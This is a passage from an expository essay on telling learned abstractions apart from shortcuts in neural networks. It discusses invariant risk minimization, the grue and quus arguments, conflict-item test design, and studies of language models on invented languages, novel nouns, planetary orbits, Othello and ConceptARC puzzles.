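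| IRM | 70.8% | 66.9% |
| Ordinary training on grey images | 73.5% | 73.0% |

IRM nearly matched the networks that had no access to colour, even though nobody had specified colour as the problem. But someone had to divide the data into suitable environments. Splitting one dataset at random would produce two environments with the same correlations, and splitting it by an arbitrary variable might create new spurious correlations.

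An invariant representation must also predict accurately. A representation that ignores the photograph and gives every bird the same features is invariant as long as the proportion of water birds stays the same, but it can't distinguish water birds from other birds. IRM avoids this by also minimizing the prediction loss.

The practical version of IRM has further weaknesses, because it replaces the strict condition with a penalty and a simple linear classifier. *The Risks of Invariant Risk Minimization* (2020) shows that a predictor can use environment-specific features, satisfy the IRM condition and still have a lower loss than the best truly invariant predictor. As *Meta-Learned Invariant Risk Minimization* (2021) summarizes the problem, IRM can fail when there are more spurious correlations than training environments. *Does Invariant Risk Minimization Capture Invariance?* (2021) proves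 that IRM with a linear classifier can miss the invariant predictor even with infinitely many environments, and can perform worse in new environments than ordinary training does. These results are evidence against the method more than against invariance as a criterion.

### A cue that never fails

More basically, the invariance criterion fails if the spurious cue is equally reliable in every training environment. Suppose colour had matched the label 85% of the time in both environments. A predictor that used both colour and shape would then be invariant across them and more accurate than one that used shape alone, so IRM's objective would not favour discarding colour. *Disentangling Spurious Correlations* (2026), which applies IRM to text, acknowledges that the method works only if spurious correlations vary between the training environments, and builds training sets in which they do.

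Researchers can sometimes break the link between two features that always appear together in the data. Even if every photograph of a water bird showed water, a researcher could paste a gull onto a forest and see what the network does. This is impossible for some pairs of features. A network that recognizes triangles by their three angles will always agree with one that counts their sides, because every polygon has as many angles as sides. Using one rule in place of the other therefore causes no errors, however the data shifts.

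The difficult cases are between these extremes, where a cue has worked in every environment so far but nobody knows whether it could fail or how to make it fail. More data of the same kind will not help, so deciding whether to trust the cue requires knowing something about why it works.

### Whether the cue causes the label

Causal knowledge can indicate which correlations would survive a change nobody has observed. For example, standing near water does not make a bird a gull, so there is reason to expect the correlation between water and gulls to fail somewhere. In the framework of Arjovsky and colleagues, a predictor is invariant across all valid interventions if and only if it uses just the direct causes of the outcome. A valid intervention must, among other conditions, leave the average outcome unchanged for given values of those causes.

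This criterion can exclude sensible cues. The gauge reading is an effect of the river's level, not a cause, yet most people would trust it more than a calculation from rainfall. It counts as unreliable only because the valid interventions include breaking the gauge. If a technician checks the gauge every day, the possibility of a break may not matter.

A feature can cause a label and still be a shortcut. Arjovsky and colleagues discuss whether image classification predicts effects from causes or causes from effects. The digit a writer has in mind causes the pixels, but the pixels cause an annotator to choose a label. If annotators use the water in the background to guess the species of blurry birds, the water is a cause of those labels, but it is still a shortcut for anyone who wants to know the species.

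### Grue and quus

Perhaps an abstraction is a concept that a network uses in every context where it applies. This definition would exclude a property that a probe can read but the network ignores, and a truth direction that reverses during a conversation. But it would still count a shortcut that the network always uses, such as identifying waterbirds by the water in the background. Researchers can also check only a finite number of contexts.

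The philosopher Nelson Goodman asked why observations support some generalizations and not others. His argument, as Buckner presents it, runs roughly as follows:

1. Every emerald that anyone has examined before a certain time t has been green.
2. Define "grue" as "green before time t or blue after it".
3. Every emerald examined so far has therefore also been grue.
4. "All emeralds are green" and "all emeralds are grue" fit these observations equally well, but disagree about emeralds after t.
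5. The observations alone are therefore no reason to prefer "green".

Whether a word mentions a time depends on the starting vocabulary, which weakens the objection that "grue" does and "green" does not. A speaker who started with "grue" and "bleen" (blue before t and green after it) would have to define "green" as "grue before t and bleen afterwards". Goodman concluded that people prefer "green" only because it is entrenched in their practices.

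Quine replied that evolution shaped which similarities people notice, because noticing useful ones helped their ancestors survive. This gives people some reason to trust "green". Buckner points out that this argument does not rule out other predicates that would work just as well, and that non-robust features may be examples. A network has a different history from a person, so it may also tend toward different generalizations.

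Kripke's version, which he based on Wittgenstein, is about which rule someone is following. Barman, Naim and Asher (2026), in *Rethinking Evaluation for Principled Generalization*, apply it to language models. The argument has these steps:

1. A person has only ever added numbers below 57.
2. Define "quus" as a function that gives the ordinary sum if both numbers are below 57, and 5 otherwise.
3. All the person's past answers fit both plus and quus.
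4. For 68 and 57, plus gives 125 and quus gives 5.
5. The past answers therefore do not settle which function the person meant by "plus".
6. Any other fact about the person, such as a disposition to answer 125, raises the same question about how it extends to new cases.
7. Nothing about the person therefore settles which function was meant.

The first five steps alone show that no finite test can prove that a network has learned the intended rule. If a test of a two-class task leaves out ten photographs, 2¹⁰ (1,024) different rules give the same labels to every photograph in the test. The last two steps are more controversial, but the conclusion about testing doesn't depend on them.

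One reply to step 6 is to look at a network's weights. Without randomness, fixed weights determine the network's answer to every input it can process. But whether a wrong answer to a long sum is a mistake in addition or a correct answer to some other function also depends on a standard from outside the network. According to Barman and colleagues, Kripke's answer was that a community's practice of correcting its members supplies this standard. They note that a benchmark is only a fixed record of such judgments.

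### Testing ten language models on abstraction and recursion

Barman and colleagues argue that evaluations should test whether a model can form a general rule and keep applying it as the cases get larger. They tested ten open models, the largest being Llama 3.1 with 70 billion parameters.

One test of abstraction used 214 school mathematics problems, each paired with a new problem that had a different story and numbers but the same structure. In one problem, someone collects 16 eggs, eats 3, uses 4 for baking and sells the rest for $2 each. The model had to write the general expression, here (a − b − c)d, and then apply its own expression to the new problem. Qwen3-32B and Qwen3-8B had similar scores when they solved the new problems directly, 91.6% and 90.2%, but scored 86.9% and 72.0% when they had to apply their own expressions.

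With quantities of up to 13 digits, these scores fell to 43.5% and 30.4%. Llama's fell from 59.3% to 2.3%, although it wrote the right expression for more than 85% of the original problems. But the difficulty may have been mostly arithmetic, since Qwen3-32B scored only 45.3% on the problems with larger quantities when it received the same values for the variables and did not have to use its expression.

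A geometry test gave the model an explicit rule, such as how to check whether three points lie on a line. The researchers counted correct yes-or-no answers, then checked whether the model's working was also correct.

| Model | Correct answers | Correct answers with correct working |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1, 70 billion parameters | 80.0% | 69.0% |
| Qwen3-8B | 66.2% | 64.8% |
| Qwen3-32B | 62.0% | 61.6% |
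| OLMo 2, 32 billion parameters | 57.4% | 17.6% |
| Qwen3-0.6B | 51.2% | 8.6% |

For recursion, each model received a rule for adding two numbers one column at a time, and had to write down every step. Qwen3-32B's accuracy fell from 90% for five-digit numbers to 39% for 35-digit numbers, and Llama's from 82% to 0%. At five digits, only 24 of Qwen3-32B's 90 correct sums came with correct steps. When adding 55,900 and 40,560, it wrote a zero for every digit of the result in its steps but then gave the correct answer, 96,460, so it clearly got the answer some other way.

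Barman and colleagues conclude that models have not fully learned to use abstraction or recursion. Their evidence is good that correct answers often did not come from the supplied rule, but weaker that the models lacked a general rule, since someone who knows how to add can still make mistakes in a long sum. They expect such mistakes to build up gradually and treat a sudden collapse in accuracy as a sign that the rule is missing. But in a separate experiment, the collapse depended partly on how the network kept track of digits. They trained Qwen3-0.6B on sums of up to 20 digits, and it got none right with 21 or 22 digits. When they added a signal that marked each digit's column but gave no instructions for carrying, it got 73% right at those lengths and 34% with 23 or 24 digits.

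They acknowledge several other limits. The problems supplied the variables, so the models did not have to decide what to abstract over. The 214 pairs were curated, the originals may have been in the training data, and nobody independently reviewed the new versions. The researchers also disabled the Qwen3 models' thinking mode, which lets them reason at length before answering, and limited the length of all answers. The results therefore do not show what these models could do with more time or tools. They also do not cover the leading commercial models.

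Kripke's argument also applies to the evaluation, because the evaluation has a finite number of cases. Even a perfect score would be consistent with many rules besides the intended one.

### Ruling out named rivals

A finite test can still rule out a particular rival explanation. Someone who answers 125 to 68 plus 57 is not following the version of quus that changes at 57. They could be following one that changes at 1,000, but another sum can test that. Barman and colleagues similarly checked the steps Qwen3-32B wrote down and ruled out the explanation that its correct sums generally came from them.

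How quickly a test rules out a rival depends on how often the rival and the intended rule disagree. If they disagree in a fraction d of the test cases, a network that follows the rival will get n independent cases right with probability

(1 − d)ⁿ.

If a network classifies birds only by the background, it errs whenever the two mismatch. When 5% of photographs mismatch, as in the training distribution, the network has a 36% chance of getting 20 in a row right. When half mismatch, the chance is about one in a million. If bird and background always match, no number of photographs will reveal that the network is using the background. Real networks make other errors too, so researchers compare error rates on photographs where bird and background match and photographs where they don't.

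Infinitely many other rules fit the data, and most will never be named or tested. People ignore them because they seem arbitrary, but this is a judgment about simplicity, and it depends on the language used to describe the rules. The judgment is usually reasonable, but it is assumed rather than shown by the test.

A usable definition should therefore name both the shifts and the rival. A rule is an abstraction of a property, relative to a stated family of shifts and a stated rival cue, if it meets two conditions:

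- The network's answers follow the property throughout the family of shifts.
- The family includes cases where the property and the rival cue call for different answers.

If the claim is about a representation inside the network, a causal intervention should also change the answers as the property predicts.

By this definition, a network that classifies birds correctly on both matching and mismatched backgrounds has an abstraction of "water bird" relative to changes of background, where the rival is the scenery. It may still use a different rival, such as a non-robust pixel pattern, which researchers would test for by making small deliberate changes to the pixels. Testing whether it uses feather colour would require photographs in which the colour doesn't match the species, because swapping backgrounds doesn't separate the two.

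## Tests that go beyond the training distribution

To show that a network has learned an abstraction, a test needs cases where relying on the property in question would produce a different answer from relying on a specific alternative. The training distribution often contains few or no such cases, so researchers have to construct them. This is fairly easy with photographs of birds, which can be pasted onto different backgrounds, but much harder with large language models, because few people outside the companies that build them know what the training data contain.

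### Building cases where the rule and the shortcut disagree

A *conflict item* is a test case on which the intended rule and a shortcut give different answers. Building a good set of them takes five steps, shown here for the birds:

1. Name the concept and the rival shortcut, here the type of bird and the scenery.
2. Build cases on which they disagree, such as gulls in a forest.
3. Match the difficulty. Pasting leaves hard edges and odd lighting, which might confuse even a network that recognizes birds. The test therefore also needs control items that are just as artificial but contain no conflict, such as gulls pasted onto a different lake.
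4. Rule out exposure in training. A network that has memorized the exceptions can get them right without the rule.
5. Vary one thing at a time. If the gulls in the forest are also smaller than those over water, a fall in accuracy could come from either difference.

Suppose a task has two possible answers, and the concept and the shortcut agree on 950 of 1,000 ordinary items. One network always follows the shortcut. Another follows the concept but makes random errors on 5% of items. Both score 95% on the ordinary items. On 200 conflict items, where the concept and the shortcut give different answers, the first gets none right and the second about 190. The table adds two more networks and 200 control items.

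| Network | Correct on 1,000 ordinary items | Correct on 200 conflict items | Correct on 200 control items |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always follows the shortcut | 950 | 0 | 200 |
| Follows the rule with 5% random errors | 950 | 190 | 190 |
| Does the same on ordinary items, but guesses on artificial ones | 950 | 100 | 100 |
| Switches at random between the rule and the shortcut | 975 | 100 | 200 |

The last two networks do equally badly on the conflict items, but for different reasons. Only the control items, which are artificial but contain no conflict, distinguish them. The third network can't handle artificial items at all, so its score on the conflict items doesn't show whether it relies on the shortcut. The fourth gets every control item right, so its errors on the conflict items must come from the shortcut.

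The ordinary test already contains 50 conflict items. Scoring them separately would show that the first network got none right and the second got about 47, a difference that isn't visible in the average alone.

If a task has many possible answers, a model's wrong answers can also help show whether it used a shortcut. In one of the arithmetic experiments with planted shortcuts, nearly all the chain-of-thought model's wrong answers were the answer the shortcut gives, which an ordinary mistake would rarely produce. But conflict items test only the alternative explanations that someone has thought of. Li and Webb's reversed-role test, for example, ruled out a shortcut based on position but not one based on groups of tokens.

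### Invented languages whose rules go against common patterns

When a language model seems to have learned a rule, the most general alternative explanation is that it continues the text with whatever usually comes next. The phrase "stochastic parrot", from a 2021 paper by Bender and colleagues, now stands for the claim that language models do little else. Zimmerman, Beauregard and colleagues (2026) tested a strong version of this claim in *LLMs are not stochastic parrots*, namely that surface patterns, such as which tokens occur together, explain everything a model does.

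The prompts described rules for fictional languages in plain English and gave no example sentences. The correct output would be very improbable in ordinary text. GPT-4o, OLMo 2, Llama 3 and Qwen3 (with and without its thinking mode) each produced 50 outputs per rule.

In the first group of tests, the researchers used letter pairs that are rare in English. In one prompt, they asked for an English story. In a second, they listed the rare pairs but still asked for an ordinary English story. In a third, they gave the same list as the building blocks of a new language and asked for a story in that language. The table shows the median share of letter pairs in the output that came from the list. The researchers removed extra text from all outputs except Llama's before calculating these shares.

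| Model | No list | List mentioned | List to be used |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0% | 0.2% | 57% |
| OLMo 2 | 0% | 0.6% | 71% |
| Qwen3, thinking | 0% | 2.1% | 63% |
| Llama 3 (raw output) | 0% | 0% | 0.04% |

The last two columns are very different for three of the models, which suggests that these models weren't just repeating unusual letters from the prompt. Llama, the only model without further training to follow instructions, did not clearly distinguish the two prompts. The test provides little evidence about whether the models produced anything like a language, because a random string of the listed pairs would score 100%.

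The second group comes closest to varying one thing at a time. The models had to add an irrelevant verb after each main verb and mark it with the ending "-qw". A second version of the prompt also specified that the added verb should be unrelated in meaning and feel random. Verbs that occur close together in English are usually related, so a model that followed common patterns would add related verbs. In every model, the paired verbs were less similar in meaning under the second version, but the models also marked fewer verbs correctly.

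The third group required translating between two invented systems. One task combines about 15 requirements. For example, "-qw" marks the past tense in the first system and the future in the second, so copying the ending gives the wrong tense. Another task combines about 17, and its correct answer shares no characters with the prompt. The prompt has "two", for instance, where the answer needs "2".

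On the first task, all the models' answers were closer to the answer key than random strings were. This is weak evidence, because getting a few endings right is enough to beat random strings. The exact matches that Qwen3 sometimes produced in thinking mode are much better evidence. On the second task, Qwen3's median similarity to the answer key was 0.65 on a scale from 0 to 1, compared with 0.06 for GPT-4o and 0 for OLMo and Llama.

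Zimmerman and colleagues conclude that the strong hypothesis is false. The exact translations support them, because nobody could produce those by following which letters usually come next. The conclusion is deliberately modest, since it requires only that some models sometimes use the content of an instruction. They say that their results do not identify the abstractions involved or show that models reason.

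### Nouns learned from images and tested in text

Grammatical number is a good test case because ordinary text contains so many cues to it. "Dogs" often occurs with "are" and "dog" with "is", so a model could learn the right verb for each noun separately, without a general concept of a plural. Testing the model on a new noun would not rule this out if it learned the noun from sentences, because they would contain the same cues.

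Studdiford and Misra (2026), in *(V)LMs generalize beyond surface co-occurrence*, taught models new nouns from pictures. They used the 2- and 4-billion-parameter versions of Qwen3-VL, which accepts images and text. They added two new tokens, written here as [wug] and [wugs]. The model processed each as a single unit, so it could not use the "-s" to recognize the plural. Training changed only the vectors for these two tokens.

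The pictures showed either one imaginary creature or two. The captions were identical apart from the new token, as in "Look at the [wug]" and "Look at the [wugs]", so only the pictures showed which token was plural. For comparison, in other runs the model learned the words without pictures, from phrases such as "One [wug]" and "Several [wugs]".

The test used only text. In each of 2,800 pairs of sentences, the model had to give a higher probability to the verb that agreed with the new noun. Up to three other nouns stood between the subject and the verb, as in "the tiny [wugs] near the lamp jump". These nouns were always singular if the subject was plural, and vice versa. Three-quarters of the pairs contained at least one such noun, and a model that used another shortcut, matching the verb to the nearest noun, would get all of them wrong.

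Over 50 runs, both models did better than chance with any number of intervening nouns, but they did worse than with real nouns and got worse as the number of intervening nouns increased. After learning from pictures, the 2-billion-parameter model was right 74.4% of the time, about what it would score by applying the rule half the time and guessing otherwise. It scored 67.4% with pictures of a different creature and 69.5% with plain pink blobs.

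Studdiford and Misra also found that, during training, the vector for [wug] moved toward those of real singular nouns and the vector for [wugs] toward those of real plurals. Before adding the new words, they had worked out interventions that changed the verb for real nouns, and these also worked on the new nouns. They found no significant difference between nouns learned from pictures and nouns learned from text, but this doesn't show that the models treat them the same way.

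This result is strong evidence against one rival explanation, that the model keeps a separate record of which verbs go with each noun. It doesn't show how the model came to have a category for plural nouns. Studdiford and Misra think the category came from words occurring together, and that the model can then extend it to words it has learned in another way. If they are right, a model can learn an abstraction from statistics. The experiment covers only two small models from one family, and only English.

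### How a model extends what it has learned

A third kind of test gives a trained model a new task. Many functions fit a small set of examples, and the ones a learner tends to learn make up its *inductive bias*. In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) argue that a model that has learned the structure behind its data should rely on that structure when it learns a new task.

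One example from Vafa and colleagues is a marker that moves along a line of five positions, starting at position 1. The moves "right, right, left" and "right, stay" both leave it at position 2. A researcher can arbitrarily label each position 0 or 1 and train the model further on a few labelled sequences. If the model tracks positions, it should then give these two sequences the same label, whatever that label is. Over many labellings, it should also tend to give different labels to sequences that end in different positions. Vafa and colleagues score both tendencies on a scale where 0 is uninformative and 1 is perfect.

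Several kinds of network learned to predict legal moves in this game every time. But a transformer scored only 0.48 for treating equal positions alike and 0.68 for distinguishing different positions. An LSTM, an older kind of network that reads a sequence one step at a time, scored 0.78 and 0.92. In the board game Othello, after the transformer learned to predict moves, its score for treating equal positions alike hardly changed (0.71 before and 0.70 after), and its score for distinguishing different positions fell from 0.84 to 0.62.

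In their best-known experiment, they trained a transformer with 109 million parameters on 10 million simulated sequences of planetary positions. On new solar systems, its predictions accounted for more than 99.99% of the variation in position. In Newtonian mechanics, the masses, relative positions and relative velocities determine how the planets move. The force between a planet and its sun is proportional to m₁m₂/r², where m₁ and m₂ are their masses and r is the distance between them.

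Vafa and colleagues trained the model further to predict this force. They then used a program to search for a formula that described its predictions. The program found a different formula for each of five samples of solar systems, and none resembled Newton's law. One was proportional to cos(cos(2.19m₁)). When a comparison model received the true masses, positions and velocities directly, the same procedure recovered the correct law every time.

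The comparison somewhat favors the second model. A planet's own mass has almost no effect on its orbit around a much heavier sun, so the orbits may have contained too little information to work out the force. But this can't be the whole explanation, because three of the five formulas leave out the distance, which is easy to calculate from the positions.

The Othello results suggest that the models learned which next moves were legal rather than the full board. When Vafa and colleagues trained a model to reconstruct the board, its reconstruction was often wrong but allowed the same legal moves as the true board. The models also tended to treat different boards alike if they allowed the same next moves. This is reasonable compression under the Information Bottleneck, because a model that only has to produce a legal next move can ignore differences between boards that don't affect which moves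 are legal.

A low score is weaker evidence that the model doesn't represent the board at all. Probes can read Othello boards very accurately from some networks, and a network could represent the board without using it when it learns a new task. Whether the network uses the board may matter more to anyone who wants to adapt it. Among the networks trained on Othello, those with better inductive bias scores also did better on new tasks that depended on the board, such as judging which player had more pieces.

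### Asking for the rule behind a solved puzzle

The Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus (ARC), which François Chollet introduced in 2019, consists of puzzles with coloured grids. Each puzzle has a few pairs of grids, in which a hidden rule turns the first grid into the second. The solver must work out the rule and apply it to a new grid. *The ConceptARC Benchmark* (2023) introduced simpler puzzles of the same kind, with several for each of 16 concepts, such as "inside and outside" and "same and different".

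*Distinguishing Performance From Competence in Evaluations of Humanlike Abstract Reasoning* (Beger, Yi and colleagues, 2025) tested o3, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro on 480 of these tasks, asking for the rule as well as the grid. It sorted the rules into those that captured the intended concept, those that fitted the examples but missed the concept, and those that did not fit the examples.

In one puzzle, the answer is the colour in the middle of a row. The models received colours as numbers from 0 to 9, which were meant to be arbitrary labels. Claude's rule was to find the numbers that occur least often, sort them and return the second smallest. This rule fits all the examples and gives the correct test answer, but it doesn't use the colours' positions in the row.

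The table shows the results when the models could also write and run Python code.

| | o3 | Claude Sonnet 4 | Gemini 2.5 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct grids, puzzles as text | 75.6% | 55.0% | 60.4% |
| Share of those with an unintended or incorrect rule | 27% | 19% | 27% |
| Correct grids, puzzles as images | 29.2% | 6.9% | 5.8% |
| Intended rules, puzzles as images | 40.0% | 14.4% | 23.5% |

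In an earlier study, people produced the correct grid 73% of the time, and about 7% of their correct grids came with an unintended or incorrect rule. Judged by grids alone, o3 does slightly better than people, but it produces both a correct grid and an intended rule only about 55% of the time.

The human score is less certain, because Beger and colleagues could not classify about 19% of the rules that people gave for correct grids. Depending on what those people had in mind, the human score would fall to between 54% and 68%. People probably did use the intended concepts more often, but the difference could be smaller than the gap between 27% and 7%. People also worked from images, and Beger and colleagues acknowledge that nobody has tested whether people would use similar numerical shortcuts if they received the puzzles as numbers.

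A stated rule is also only indirect evidence of how a model reached its answer, because the model could find the grid in some other way and then describe a rule that fits it. This is true even though the rule matched the model's grid in more than 90% of the cases that Beger and colleagues checked. In a smaller experiment with three attempts per task, all three rules fell into the same class only about 55% of the time.

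### When nobody knows what is out of distribution

Conflict items are informative only if the model has not learned their answers, which is hard to establish when the training data come from much of the web. To check for exact copies, the simplest problem, Zimmerman and colleagues searched eight large training corpora for 19 strings from their prompts and answers. They found only one, in a few unrelated texts. But they searched only public corpora, including OLMo's, and the training data of the best-performing models, GPT-4o and Qwen3, are not public.

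A type of task can be familiar to a model even if the training data contains no copies of the test. The web contains many invented languages, secret codes and grammar exercises, and a model may have learned from them how to apply rules of this kind. The test would then be closer to the training distribution than the strange output suggests. This would not make the strong parrot hypothesis true, since the model would still have to apply the particular rules in the prompt.

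Once a test is published, later models may train on it, and ConceptARC has been public since 2023. For *ConceptARC at Scale*, Mondorf, Deliège and colleagues (2026) wrote a program that generates new puzzles for the same 16 concepts, and used it to make 1,600. Eight open-weight reasoning models averaged 54.4% on the old puzzles and 31.2% on the new ones.

This fall would be expected if the models had learned the old puzzles, but the new ones may simply be harder. For example, the old counting puzzles usually show the count as separate bars, while the new ones draw it as coloured stripes over the original grid. Mondorf and colleagues say only that they cannot rule out contamination. Testing people on both sets would help separate the two explanations. Most people would know neither set, so a similar fall in their scores would suggest that the new puzzles are harder.

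Beger and colleagues tested GPT-5.2 on the public puzzles of ARC-AGI-1 (the current name of the original ARC) and its successor, ARC-AGI-2, after replacing the digits with symbols. For example, 0 became an exclamation mark and 1 a question mark. The puzzles were otherwise identical, but accuracy was substantially lower on both sets. The researchers infer that training on ARC puzzles had fitted the model too closely to the usual digits.

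Another possible explanation is that grids of punctuation are harder for models to process, whatever the puzzle. To distinguish these explanations, a researcher could give the model old and new puzzles, each in both digits and symbols. If symbols lower the score only on the old puzzles, familiarity with those puzzles is the likely cause. If they lower it equally on both, the cause is more likely to be the format, or a general reliance on digits that extends to new puzzles.

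Small networks avoid much of this uncertainty because researchers know everything in the training data. Vafa and colleagues could be sure that their model had learned only from orbits. But such a model may differ greatly from one also trained on physics textbooks.

### What a failure can mean

A model can have a concept and fail to produce the right answer for some other reason. This is clearest in the results for puzzles given as images, where each of the three models stated the intended rule more often than it produced the correct grid. Beger and colleagues found that the models often misjudged the size of the grid. Giving o3 Python tools raised its score from 5.6% to 29.2%, apparently because it could then use image-processing programs to read the picture. o3 scored 77.1% on the same puzzles given as text, so the 5.6% is weak evidence that it lacked the concepts.

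*Comparing Humans, GPT-4, and GPT-4V On Abstraction and Reasoning Tasks* (Mitchell, 2023) had already found that the image version of GPT-4 did substantially worse on ConceptARC than the text-only version. That is evidence of a gap between models and people in solving the puzzles, but the later rules suggest that part of the image version's gap may have come from misreading the grids.

Unfamiliar output can have a similar effect. GPT-4o did fairly well on the invented-language translation task that used letters and very poorly on the one that used digits and punctuation. The second task also had slightly more requirements, so the format may not be the only cause. But across seven of the tasks, the best single predictor of a low score was a correct output with no ordinary English. Zimmerman and colleagues treat this finding as exploratory because it comes from so few tasks and models.

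ARC-AGI scores also depend on how much computation a model uses. A pre-release version of o3 scored 76% on a set of 100 ARC-AGI-1 puzzles at its low-effort setting and 88% at its high-effort setting. The model was the same, so the extra 12 points came from more computation and not from new concepts in its parameters. An ARC-AGI score therefore measures a model together with its settings and tools, and two models can be compared fairly only if these are the same.

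Failures can also come from inconsistency. Each of the new puzzles by Mondorf and colleagues has ten test grids. The best model, Qwen3.5 with 27 billion parameters, solved at least one grid in 93.2% of the puzzles but all ten in only 23.2%, so in 70% of the puzzles it got some grids right and others wrong.

It may have had a partly correct rule for those puzzles, or it may have had the right rule but trouble applying it. A solver with the right rule but a 10% chance of a mistake on each grid would complete all ten only 35% of the time. Flawed puzzles probably don't explain the failures, because the researchers reviewed every puzzle by hand, and at least one model solved all ten grids for 68.9% of them.

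A model may also have had too few examples to settle on a rule. Mondorf and colleagues trained a small network with 18 million parameters from scratch on the puzzles. With three examples per puzzle, it solved 17.6% of the test grids and completed only 2% of the puzzles. With 24 examples, it solved 77.4% of the same grids and completed 58.3% of the puzzles. The network was clearly able to represent many of the rules, since only the number of examples had changed. (Its scores are then higher than those of the language models, but they had only three examples.)

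### What a high score can mean

The 2024 ARC competition offered a grand prize for solving more than 85% of a private set of puzzles, but the best entry reached about 54%. Soon afterwards, a pre-release version of o3 scored 88% on a different set, which Chollet called "a genuine breakthrough". People averaged 64% on a somewhat easier public set. These scores count only correct grids, and on ConceptARC a later version of o3 sometimes produced correct grids while giving rules that nobody intended.

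A rule based on a coincidence is less likely to give the right answer on ten test grids than on one. This is one reason why the 23.2% for complete puzzles is more informative than the 93.2% for at least one grid. However, extra grids help only if some of them lack the coincidence, so that the rule fails on them.

A model may also represent the puzzles by a different concept from the one in the benchmark's labels. Mondorf and colleagues compared the vectors that Qwen3.5 produced after reading the examples for each puzzle. They took one puzzle, a second with the same label and a third without it, and checked whether the first puzzle's vector was closer to the second's than to the third's. By chance, this would happen half the time. In the layer with the clearest pattern, it happened 73.4% of the time when the label was the operation that the puzzle required, such as recolouring or moving an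 object, and 64.5% when it was the benchmark's concept, such as "inside and outside". The figure for operations was still 71.6% when they compared only puzzles whose grids looked similar.

This suggests that the model groups puzzles by what the solver has to do, even when they look different. That could be a useful abstraction, but a high score on the "inside and outside" puzzles would not show that the model organizes them around containment. Mondorf and colleagues point out that they have not yet intervened on these vectors, so it is not yet known whether the model uses the grouping when it solves a puzzle.

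No finite set of puzzles can exclude every unintended rule, as the argument about plus and quus showed. But when a model states its rule, researchers can test that specific rule against the intended one. Suppose a puzzle's test grid is a row of three colours numbered 3, 5 and 8. The middle colour is 5, and Claude's rule also gives 5, because each number occurs once and 5 is the second smallest. If a researcher renumbers the colours so that the row reads 5, 8, 3, the middle colour becomes 8 but Claude's rule still gives 5. The puzzle looks the same to a person and is no harder. A program that generates puzzles could produce hundreds of these conflict items for the rule the model stated.
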